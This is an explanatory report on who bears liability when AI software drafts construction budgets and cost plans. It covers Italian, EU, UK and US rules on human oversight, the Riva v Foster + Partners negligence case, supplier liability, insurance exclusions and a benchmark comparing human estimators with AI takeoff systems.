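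One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not read the water level in a critical tank directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the control room displayed wrong information and that managers had ignored problems with clogged filters.

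An engineer could end up in a similar position. Suppose a firm buys estimating software and expects its only licensed engineer to seal 20 reports in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. The software has a fault that sometimes leaves out the drainage for a retaining wall. The engineer's name is on every report, even though the supplier created the fault and the managers set the pace.

The usual reply is that a professional can refuse to sign. The operators at Three Mile Island had to act quickly on the readings they had, but a cost report can wait until the engineer is satisfied with it. The NCEES rules forbid engineers to seal work that was not under their responsible charge. On this view, an engineer who seals 20 reports a day deserves blame for certifying that they controlled the work when they knew they did not, regardless of who caused the software fault.

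That is a convincing answer to the engineer who signs after ten minutes, but less so when the engineer has checked carefully and the fault is hard to see, because they have no reason to refuse. An engineer who refuses can also lose their job. The NCEES rules require engineers to notify their employer or client, and any appropriate authority, when someone overrules their judgment and endangers public health, safety or welfare. This requirement plainly covers an unsafe wall but may not cover a pricing error.

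An engineer's freedom to refuse to seal a document does not justify blaming only the engineer. The NCEES template also lets boards discipline engineering firms, so a board could act against the firm that demanded 20 reports a day. In Alberta, licensed engineers who develop AI products must validate and authenticate those products, according to APEGA. Licensing boards generally have no authority over a software company that employs no licensed engineers.

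The firm has the most direct way to keep its engineer from being blamed for errors they had little chance to catch, because it sets the workload. If a proper review takes two hours, the engineer can seal at most four reports in an eight-hour day.

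## Italian and EU law on human oversight

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132/2025, an act of parliament that took effect on October 10, 2025, limits professional use of AI in all the intellectual professions, from law to engineering. RICS and the engineering boards, by contrast, each write rules for a single profession. Meo (2025), in *Intelligenza Artificiale*, calls this limit a distinctly Italian feature of a law that otherwise serves as a bridge to the EU's AI Act.

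*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) allows professionals to use AI only for activities that are instrumental to their work or support it, and the intellectual work that the client commissioned must prevail. Professionals must also tell the client about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

Article 13 applies to engineers, architects and *geometri* (surveyors who also design small buildings) when they prepare a client's budget. It probably doesn't apply to building contractors who send quotes, because contracting is a business rather than an intellectual profession.

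Article 13 requires a professional's own work to prevail, and the engineers' national body treats this rule as binding. A geometra could challenge it by citing Article 3(5), under which the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, since the AI Act contains no such requirement. But Article 3(5) concerns duties attached to AI systems and models, while Article 13 governs how a professional performs a contract.

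### What "prevail" could measure

The law does not define "prevail", and the possible ways of measuring it give conflicting results. For example, a geometra might prepare a €300,000 budget for renovating a farmhouse, with 200 line items. The job would take 40 hours by hand. An AI program drafts 180 of the lines in ten minutes. The geometra spends six hours visiting the site, choosing the specification, checking the draft and pricing the other 20 lines. Those 20 lines cover the roof, earthquake strengthening and heating, and total €170,000. The geometra makes ten of the twelve choices that each change the budget total by more than €5,000.

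| Measure | Geometra's share | Does the geometra's work prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent, compared with the program's | 6 hours of 6 hours 10 minutes (97%) | Yes |
| Time spent, compared with doing it all by hand | 6 hours of 40 (15%) | No |
| Lines drafted | 20 of 200 (10%) | No |
| Value of the lines drafted | €170,000 of €300,000 (57%) | Yes, narrowly |
| Main cost decisions | 10 of 12 (83%) | Yes |

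Comparing the geometra's time with the program's is almost useless as a test, because someone who only read the draft for 20 minutes would still account for two-thirds of the time. Counting lines or hours saved would be too strict, because it would prohibit most software worth buying.

Measuring the share by value is more sensible, since a professional's work on expensive items counts for more. But a single item can decide the result. If the geometra let the program price the heating at €30,000, their share would fall to €140,000, or 47 percent.

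Decisions fit the wording of Article 13 most closely, because it is about *intellectual* work. Looking up 180 unit prices takes time but little judgment, whereas deciding how much strengthening an old wall needs takes training. But somebody has to list the decisions, and if the program silently defaults to ordinary plaster where the building needs lime, nobody may notice that there was a choice.

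The answer also depends on what the client ordered, because the work that must prevail is the work the contract is for. A client who asks whether a renovation is affordable is paying mainly for judgment. If the client supplies finished drawings and asks only for the quantities, the job is measurement, and the program may do nearly all of it.

An older Italian rule, Article 2232 of the Civil Code, is less strict about help from people. It lets a professional use assistants under their own direction and responsibility, if the contract or custom allows it and the nature of the work permits. A geometra whose trainee had drafted the same 180 lines would not have had to show whose work prevailed. Fabiano (2025), in *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*, sees delicate problems in applying the new rule because of the particular nature of professional services.

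"Prevail" probably doesn't just mean that the professional has the final say, because Parliament used different words elsewhere in the same law to reserve decisions to people. Article 7 leaves medical decisions to doctors, and Article 15 reserves decisions on law and evidence to judges. A court could therefore reasonably expect the geometra to do more than sign the document at the end.

No published ruling appears to apply the word "prevail" to a construction budget. In the closest decision, from October 2025, the regional administrative court in Milan referred a lawyer to the bar after the lawyer had used AI to find precedents that did not support the case. The court held that whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, however they wrote it. This is the ordinary rule on responsibility, so the decision leaves the meaning of "prevail" open.

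### Guidance from the professional orders

Italian professionals register with an order, which can discipline them. The engineers' orders have the most detailed guidance. C3I, a committee of their national council, issued *Impatto della Legge 132/2025 (in vigore dal 10/10/2025) sulla professione di ingegnere* (2025) the day before the law took effect. It describes the engineer's own intellectual work as central to the service, but the AI uses it permits include structural calculations and drafts of technical documents, reports and drawings. Under this guidance, an engineer can let software draft most of a budget, provided the technical judgment remains their own.

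C3I also advises engineers to document how they used AI so they can show they controlled the process. For the farmhouse, a note listing the twelve main decisions and who made each would be better evidence of this control than a timesheet.

Article 13 sets no penalty, but the engineers' national council approved a new code of conduct on June 23, 2026 that provides for discipline, CNI's *Nuovo Codice deontologico degli Ingegneri italiani* (2026). Under the code, engineers must ensure that the service is predominantly the result of their own intellectual activity. They must tell the client before using AI, and explain the system's characteristics and purpose. Engineers can be disciplined for failing to give this information in full or for using AI improperly. They also answer for results that their employees and collaborators produce with AI, so the head of a practice needs to know whether trainees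 are using it.

Two older rules in the code may matter just as much for a budget. Engineers may sign only work that they performed or directed, which resembles the American idea of responsible charge. Before they certify anything, they must check that it matches the facts and the site. An engineer who certifies quantities for the farmhouse without checking the draft against the building could therefore be in breach, even if they told the client everything about the software.

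Each local order must adopt the code by formal resolution before it binds the order's engineers. Orders may amend the code, so the details can differ between provinces.

Architects and surveyors (*geometri*) have less guidance. When CNI sent out its code on July 31, 2026, it knew of only one other profession, the accountants, that had updated its code since the law passed. The accountants' council has also published a model contract clause for informing clients, according to Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*. Architects and surveyors must still comply with Article 13, but may have to borrow the notice's wording from another profession.

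For the farmhouse, a useful notice would name the program, explain that it measured quantities and suggested prices, and state which lines the geometra priced personally. It is less clear how much else the notice should cover. RICS limits its duties to AI with a material impact on the service, but Article 13 has no such threshold. Read literally, it covers an AI feature that edits the covering email as well as one that prices the roof. A notice listing every such feature would be exhaustive but hardly clear or simple.

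### The draft decrees on training and fees

Law 132/2025 also instructed the government to write more detailed rules. The draft decree in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026) would require the professional orders to teach AI in initial and continuing training, with a minimum number of hours. The courses would cover the technology, the law and professional ethics, including what to tell clients.

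Another article would let the fair fee for a service vary with the software's risk class under the AI Act. The government reasons that riskier systems need more skill and more checking. LaC News24's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Governo ha approvato i primi decreti attuativi* reports that it wants fees to reflect the professional's real contribution. The risk class is a poor guide to the work of checking a budget. Most estimating software is not high-risk, but checking 180 drafted lines takes the same time whatever the software's class.

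A companion decree, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), deals with civil and criminal liability. Both decrees were still drafts in late July 2026, when Italy's data protection authority gave its opinion on the training decree. The authority was also examining the liability decree (Garante Privacy, 2026).

### What the AI Act demands of oversight

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, divides oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The main oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

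Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
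- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

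These articles are more realistic than a bare instruction to check, because they account for an overseer's need for a usable system and the power to overrule it, and for people's tendency to trust software too readily. But the duty on automation bias is only to help people remain *aware* of it. A supplier might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, although knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily make anyone check more carefully. A later section covers this question.

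Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. It does require this for some remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for someone to monitor many outputs and step in when necessary. The Act sets no minimum detection rate or time per decision.

### Why most quotes and budgets fall outside the high-risk list

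An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. One is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or to be such a product itself, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. A program that prices a lift is not part of the lift's safety system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law, has narrowed the meaning of "safety component", and its explanatory recitals exclude AI that only assists users, saves time or adds convenience.

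The other route is the list in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Pricing building work is not on the list. The Act is mainly concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, and underpricing a roof normally causes a financial loss without threatening any of these.

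Quoting software can become high-risk under the EU AI Act if it calculates labor from individual workers' performance. For example, a roofing firm might buy a program that scores each roofer on past speed, assigns the fastest to fixed-price jobs and uses the scores to calculate the labor line of the quote. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate workers' performance or to assign tasks based on individual behavior. The Act has an exception for minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but it never applies to a system that profiles individuals. This program does, so it is high-risk, even though the homeowner sees only an ordinary price. A program that used the whole crew's average speed and didn't assign workers would normally not be high-risk.

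A firm that builds the same scheme with a general-purpose chatbot could take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than the deployer's. Article 25 imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending law postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That law did not change the Act's general application date (FPF 2026, timeline).

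| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | AI literacy duty for providers and deployers, in a softer form since July 27, 2026 |
| August 2, 2026 | General application of the Act, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| December 2, 2026 | End of the grace period for marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list, including the roofers' program |
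| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The postponement also helps suppliers who start selling early. If the roofers' program is on sale before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The roofing firm could then use it for years without having to assign a trained overseer under Article 26.

The literacy duty is the most relevant to an ordinary contractor today because it covers AI systems of every risk class. A firm that uses AI to draft quotes must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their experience and how they use it. Under the amended wording, the firm doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A one-hour session showing estimators where the takeoff program has gone wrong on past jobs would be a reasonable start.

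Even if an AI system is not on the high-risk list, contract and negligence law still help determine who pays for a bad budget it drafted. The next section covers both, along with the EU Product Liability Directive.

### California's rule for medical decisions

California has a more specific rule for medicine. SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

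Under Article 13, a geometra has to work out how much of a budget must be their own work. SB 1120 instead specifies the decision, who must make it and what they must consider. A similar rule for budgets might allow only a qualified surveyor to tell a client that a figure is enough to complete the build, and only after considering the drawings, the specification and the site conditions. The software could then draft all 200 lines, and nobody would need to decide whether its work or the surveyor's prevailed.

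Even a law that specifies who must make a decision doesn't ensure that they consider the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The reported events predate SB 1120, which now requires reviewers to consider each patient's circumstances. But the statute sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to prove from the insurer's records that a reviewer had not considered them.

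### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. The paper examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement.

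The first step in the argument is the empirical claim that people often can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling which is which. A later section examines the evidence on over-trust. The second step is that when lawmakers rely on people anyway, the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and suppliers can then blame the overseer when the tool fails, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

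In construction, this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose an estimating program leaves out drainage in one budget in ten. The supplier's terms require a professional to review every output, so the supplier doesn't rush to fix the fault. The firm buys the program because a geometra will check its output, and the client accepts the budget because a geometra has signed it. All three rely on the geometra's check, but nobody has measured how often it catches errors.

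Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

### Reasons to keep the rules

Green's evidence comes mainly from government decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A geometra who doubts a wall area can measure the wall, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Oversight is therefore more feasible for quantities than for many of the predictions Green discusses, although prices and missing items are harder to check than areas.

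Even a mediocre reviewer helps if the software stays the same. If a program makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 budgets and a reviewer catches half of them, 5 faulty budgets reach clients instead of 10. Green worries that the reviewer's presence persuades people to accept a worse program. If the profession came to tolerate one that made serious errors in 24 of every 100 budgets, 12 faulty budgets would get past the same reviewer, more than the better program would have produced with no review.

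If a reviewer catches half the errors, the rule does net harm only if it leads people to accept software more than twice as faulty as they otherwise would. If the reviewer catches 80 percent, the software would have to be more than five times as faulty. If the reviewer catches 10 percent, software just over 11 percent more faulty would be enough. Whether an oversight rule is worth having therefore depends heavily on the reviewer's detection rate, which neither Article 13 nor the AI Act requires anyone to measure.

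Green's remedy would be hard to apply to small practices. A public authority can hold a consultation before it buys software to assess benefit claims, but a geometra who works alone can't do so before buying a takeoff program. A professional order could partly replace the consultation by testing widely used programs on finished projects and publishing the errors that its members found and missed.

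If Article 13 were repealed, geometri would go on using AI software and would still be liable for their budgets, but clients would lose their statutory right to be told about its use. A client who learns that a program priced 180 of a budget's 200 lines can at least ask which ones the geometra checked.

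## A wrong budget in court: negligence, software suppliers and insurance

A mistaken quote can bind a contractor even if the contractor was not careless. But a professional who prepares a budget doesn't usually promise that anyone will build for that figure, so a client who loses money over it normally has to prove negligence. An English case about a hotel near Heathrow Airport shows how a client can prove negligence and still recover only part of the loss. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning applies easily to a budget drafted by software.

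### A £195 million design for a £100 million budget

Fraser (2017), in *Riva Properties Ltd & Ors v Foster + Partners Ltd*, found the architects Foster + Partners liable for designing a hotel that cost nearly twice what their client could spend. The client, the businessman John Dhanoa, had bought the site for £14.5 million and wanted a five-star hotel with 500 rooms. He gave the architects a budget of £70 million in July 2007. By September the budget was £70 million to £100 million, including professional fees and furnishings.

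The architects denied at trial that he had ever given them a budget, but their own emails helped persuade the judge that he had. In August 2007 they had multiplied 500 rooms by £150,000 to get £75 million, and used that figure to work out their fee.

They designed 600 rooms in separate pavilions under a giant glass envelope, with seven levels of basement. In early 2008 the client's cost consultant, EC Harris, priced the scheme at £195 million, or £325,000 per room. The Sofitel at Heathrow, which Dhanoa admired, had cost £200,000 per room. At that rate, 500 rooms would cost £100 million.

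Dhanoa hoped to close the gap through value engineering, which means changing the specification or construction method to save money without major cuts in scope. At a meeting in March 2008 he asked Hugh Stewart, one of the architects, whether this could bring the cost down to £70 million, then £80 million, then £90 million. Stewart said no each time, but yes to £100 million, which would have meant a cut of 49 percent. Stewart testified that savings on the existing design would have been 10 to 15 percent at most, which would have left a cost of at least £166 million.

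Stewart denied giving this advice, but the judge believed Dhanoa, who had kept paying for the scheme. It received planning permission in early 2009. Other advisers finally convinced Dhanoa in 2011 that it could never cost as little as £100 million.

### What the architects did wrong

The contract required the skill and care of experienced architects working on projects of similar scale and character. Fraser found that the architects had breached it first by skipping the opening stages of the work, when they should have identified the budget as a constraint on the design, and then by giving negligent advice about value engineering.

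Their main defense was that costs were the quantity surveyor's responsibility. Fraser agreed that they did not have to provide detailed cost advice, but held that designing to a budget is a different task. An architect can tell without a surveyor that removing a giant glass envelope or a seventh basement would save money.

The expert architects on both sides agreed that the advice about £100 million was negligent if Stewart gave it. Fraser would have reached the same result even if Stewart had said nothing. An internal email from February 2008 showed that the firm knew the client was counting on a cost of about £100 million, so it had a duty to warn him that this was impossible.

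To decide what a competent architect would have done, the judge used the expert evidence and a handbook from the Royal Institute of British Architects, which tells architects to obtain the client's budget and check it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Are architects obliged to advise on budget?* (2017), notes that the judgment did not change the law and rests on fairly unusual facts. Few designs exceed the budget by 95 percent, and a client whose architect had exceeded it by 10 percent would have found it much harder to prove negligence.

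### Why the client recovered £3.6 million

Dhanoa's companies claimed £16.327 million in lost profits and got none of it. After the financial crisis, lenders wanted borrowers to put in more of their own money than he had. He could not have financed even a £100 million hotel, so the architects' mistakes were not the effective cause of the lost profits. Fraser added that an architect's duty does not include protecting a client from a credit crunch.

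The court awarded £3,604,694.36 as the estimated cost of repeating the design and planning work. It based this estimate mainly on the fees already spent on the unusable scheme. It rejected all 14 of the architects' allegations that Dhanoa's own negligence had contributed to the loss.

The award is less than 4 percent of the £95 million gap between the design and the budget, because a client given a negligent budget can recover only the loss that the negligence caused. The contract also limited the architects' liability to £10 million, so the client could not have recovered the full £16 million in lost profits even if that claim had succeeded completely.

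### The same hotel with an AI-drafted cost plan

Suppose a surveyor, rather than EC Harris, prices the scheme in February 2008 using an AI program. The program leaves out most of the basements and the glass envelope and produces a total of £98 million. The surveyor forwards this figure without checking it, and Dhanoa pays for the planning application.

Dhanoa had spent about £1.24 million on fees by that February, and spent about £4 million in total. A correct figure could have saved him only the later fees, so his claim against this surveyor would be worth at most about £2.8 million. He would also have to show that the correct figure would have made him stop. In the real case, he testified that he would immediately have changed to a more modest scheme.

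The surveyor could not defend the claim by blaming the program. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It treats AI as a tool like any other and says a professional who fails to oversee its outputs is likely to be negligent, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The statement doesn't bind courts, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier ones.

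According to the summary in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce's list of failures also includes not testing the system for the task, not understanding its limits and not being open with the client about its use. Not all of these would lead to damages here. If the surveyor had checked the plan thoroughly but not told the client about the software, that might be a breach, but the client would struggle to show that it caused him any loss.

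Negligence is easy to prove in this example because a simple check would have exposed the error. A total of £98 million for 600 rooms is about £163,000 per room, well below the Sofitel's £200,000, even though the scheme is far more elaborate. If the program had instead priced the scheme at £180 million, 8 percent too low, the cost would have been £300,000 per room, which would not look obviously wrong. The surveyor might then have a good defense if they had tested the program on earlier projects, measured the most expensive items independently and still missed the error.

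The client also has to prove that a proper review would probably have found the mistake. If tests showed that competent surveyors find such an error 80 percent of the time, a judge could readily conclude that skipping the review caused the loss. If they find it only 30 percent of the time, a surveyor who checked nothing might escape liability, because a careful colleague would probably have missed it too. Such tests would be only part of the evidence, since the judge would look at this particular error in this plan.

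### How much checking the law expects

American courts sometimes use a formula to decide whether someone took enough care. As JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, explains, a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a ten-hour review costs £1,000 and lowers the chance of a serious error in the hotel's cost plan from 2 percent to 1 percent. With £2.8 million at stake, the review reduces the expected loss by £28,000, so skipping it would be negligent. On a £300 repair, the same drop in risk reduces the expected loss by at most £3, which pays for less than two minutes of a surveyor's time at £100 an hour.

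Judges rarely have such exact numbers, but the formula explains why a court could expect a line-by-line review of one document and accept a quick look at another. This reasoning holds only if review works. JOLT Digest warns that people's cognitive limits could make the reviewer a "liability sponge" for defects in the system, a problem similar to Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Which records would help

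A surveyor defending an AI-drafted cost plan would want a dated note of what they checked, what they compared it with and what they changed. The firm should also keep the drawings it uploaded, the prompts, the program's first output and the software version. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce expects expert witnesses to rerun and vary prompts to work out why a program gave a particular answer. The experts can't do this reliably if the firm kept only the final plan, or if the supplier has since replaced the model. Many AI programs also give different answers to the same prompt, so one rerun would prove little.

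The hotel case shows how missing records can weaken a defence. In 2010 a project manager working for Dhanoa asked the architects for minutes, weekly reports and the agreed brief, much of which did not exist. Stewart claimed for the first time under cross-examination to have warned Dhanoa that £100 million was out of reach, but an email to the client at the time would have been far more convincing.

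Records can also help the client, as the architects' internal emails did. If the software's log shows that a surveyor had a 60-page cost plan open for 40 seconds before approving it, a signed statement that they reviewed it carefully will be weak evidence.

### When failing to use AI could be negligent

The taskforce also thinks a professional can be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable professional of the same rank and specialism would have used it. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use an affordable, highly effective system for spotting tumors, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for anomalies in a very large set of similar transactions.

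The auditor is the closest parallel to a surveyor checking a long bill of quantities. Suppose a bill has 3,000 lines and a misplaced decimal point makes one unit price ten times too high. A tired surveyor might miss it, but software that compares every price with past projects would probably flag it. If most surveyors ran such a check, one who didn't could have trouble defending the omission.

Construction professionals are probably not yet negligent if they choose not to use AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies inform the standard of care. RICS doesn't require surveyors to use AI, and its survey found that only a minority of construction professionals used it regularly. The standard could change quickly if a cheap tool proved reliable and most firms adopted it.

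Courts have had little chance to test this. Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, wrote in the foreword to the taskforce's statement that few AI liability cases had reached the courts.

### Why the software supplier may pay very little

A surveyor who has to pay the client £2.8 million will want to recover it from the company whose program overlooked the basements. The obvious claim is under the software contract, but standard terms often disclaim accuracy and cap the supplier's liability, for example at one year's fees. If the surveyor pays £6,000 a year for the program, that cap would limit recovery to about 0.2 percent of the loss.

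An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms, although some cross-border contracts fall outside that rule. The surveyor might argue that a £6,000 cap is absurd for software used to price £100 million buildings. The supplier would reply that the subscription is cheap because it doesn't include insurance for every project, and that users were told in the terms to check the output. The supplier's second point is strong against a professional who had their own duty to check.

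The client has no contract with the supplier and would have to sue in negligence. English courts are cautious about such claims when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. In the hotel case, for example, only one of Dhanoa's companies had signed the contract with the architects, and Fraser held that the architects owed no duty of care to two others, even though one of them had bought the site. The contract provided ways to give other companies rights against the architects, but nobody had used them.

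A software supplier that has never heard of the client is even more remote. The developer of the underlying language model is more remote than the supplier, because it may not know that anyone uses the model to price buildings. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

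English law also allows one party to claim a contribution from another that is liable for the same damage. The surveyor can claim one from the software supplier only if the supplier is itself liable to the client. If the client can't sue the supplier for a purely financial loss, the surveyor can't claim a contribution.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

New EU rules make it easier to sue the maker of defective software, but they rarely help with a bad budget. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026.

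Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Dhanoa's could not. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss does not trigger liability.

Suppose a program prices a house extension at €120,000 and the lowest quote is €150,000. The homeowner has paid for drawings of an extension they can't afford to build, but they haven't been injured and their property and data are undamaged, so the directive gives them no claim. They could still sue whoever prepared the budget under national contract or negligence law. If the program also chose the size of a roof beam, and the beam was too weak and fell on the homeowner, they could claim under the directive for the injury.

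The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce thinks software supplied on its own or as an online service is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act.

### How professional indemnity insurance responds

Since the supplier will probably pay little, the surveyor's own insurance matters a great deal. Professional indemnity insurance, which US insurers usually call errors and omissions (E&O) cover, protects a professional, up to a limit, against claims that their negligence caused someone a loss. Foster + Partners first proposed £5 million of cover for the hotel, and doubled it after learning that the scheme might cost £100 million.

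If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer would normally have to treat a claim over an unchecked cost plan like any other professional negligence claim. The law firm Fenwick says insurers used to deal with AI risks implicitly in this way, but are now moving toward express cover or, more commonly, exclusions.

A new exclusion in a professional indemnity policy can affect old work, because these policies usually cover claims that clients make during the policy year, whenever the professional did the work. Stewart gave the advice about value engineering in March 2008, and the claimants did not sue until March 2015. A surveyor who issues an AI-drafted budget today may therefore have to rely on the wording of a policy they buy years from now.

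### The Verisk and Berkley exclusions

The most widely discussed exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for US insurers. They became available in January 2026, as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported. Each insurer decides whether to use them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly apply to state regulators to use the exclusions.

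W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written a broader exclusion that it calls "absolute". It covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

| Exclusion | Policy type | What the insurer no longer covers | Effect on a claim over a wrong budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel, arising from generative AI | Usually none |
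| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | Usually none |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Injury and property damage arising from generative AI | Usually none |
| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', E&O, and fiduciary liability | Claims based on AI use, broadly defined | Could remove the cover entirely |

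The Verisk forms make little difference to a mispriced budget because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial loss. They matter more when an error causes physical damage on site. Suppose a contractor uses a chatbot to write the work plan for an excavation, the plan leaves out temporary supports, and a neighbor's wall collapses. General liability insurance would normally pay for the wall, but Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note to the construction industry, warns that CG 40 47 targets claims arising from generative AI outputs.

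The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", and their reach depends on this definition. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for completed work uses the same term. A chatbot that writes a work plan clearly qualifies. A program that only measures walls and returns numbers is harder to classify, since a number could count as a response.

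Berkley's wording is a much greater threat to surveyors and engineers because it applies to the type of policy that pays for bad budgets. The word "alleged" means that even a surveyor who priced the whole hotel by hand could lose cover if the client's claim accused them of using AI. A firm should therefore read the exclusions in its E&O policy at every renewal. Some insurers now sell separate AI cover, including Munich Re and the startup Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London.

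### Whether insurers ask about human review

In April 2026 the law firm DAC Beachcroft spoke to a forum of Lloyd's insurers about how to word policies for AI. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) covers absolute exclusions and questions for the proposal form, which a firm fills in to apply for insurance. Insurers are considering what to ask, but it is unclear how many already ask about human review or make it a condition of cover.

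A firm that does get the question has to answer it accurately. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give its insurer a fair picture of the risk. Suppose a surveying firm states that a qualified surveyor reviews every AI-drafted budget, when only one in five is reviewed. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start and refuse all claims. If it was innocent or merely careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. An insurer that charged £8,000 but would have charged £10,000 can reduce each payment to 80 percent, so the firm would have to pay £100,000 of a £500,000 claim itself.

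## Estimators and AI measured on the same house plans

A client who sues over an unchecked budget may have to show that a careful review would have caught the error. Whether a review would catch it depends partly on which errors people and software tend to make. The most detailed evidence on building quantities comes from *Handoff-H1*, which Handoff AI published in August 2026. *Handoff-H1* compared professional estimators, seven general AI models and H1, the takeoff system Handoff AI sells, on the same house plans. Most of the estimators' errors were missing items, while H1 and the best general models more often got quantities wrong.

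### How the test worked

Handoff used ten sets of drawings from real residential projects, with 1,348 scored line items in nine trades. The items are the main materials, such as joists, drywall sheets and roof panels. Handoff left out labor and minor items such as fasteners because those quantities depend too much on each builder's preferences to have one right answer.

The company paid independent estimators with at least five years' experience to prepare complete takeoffs for the reference answers. Its own construction experts then audited these, first for structure and naming, then for missing items and wrong quantities, and corrected them by hand without AI. A takeoff became the reference once at least two of the experts and two independent estimators had accepted it. Handoff calculated the human score by comparing one independent estimator's takeoff of each house with the reference.

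H1 and the general models started from the same PDF files. The general models worked as agents that could use tools to inspect the drawings. H1 adds vision software that recognizes walls, doors and fixtures. It also has a database of building conventions and a separate pass that checks for missed items and implausible quantities. The conventions matter because many quantities are not on the drawings. For example, a plan may show a 44-foot wall but not the number of studs it needs, which is 34 at the common spacing of 16 inches, plus extras for corners and openings.

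### Coverage, precision and the combined score

The first measure, coverage, is the share of reference items that a takeoff includes with a matching specification. If the reference lists half-inch drywall and the takeoff lists five-eighths, the item counts as missing even if the area is right. The second measure, precision, is the share of matched items whose quantity is within 25 percent of the reference. An AI model, GPT-5.5, matched the items, and Handoff averaged its judgments over ten runs.

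The combined score multiplies the two measures and gives precision more weight:

score = coverage<sup>0.4</sup> × precision<sup>0.6</sup>

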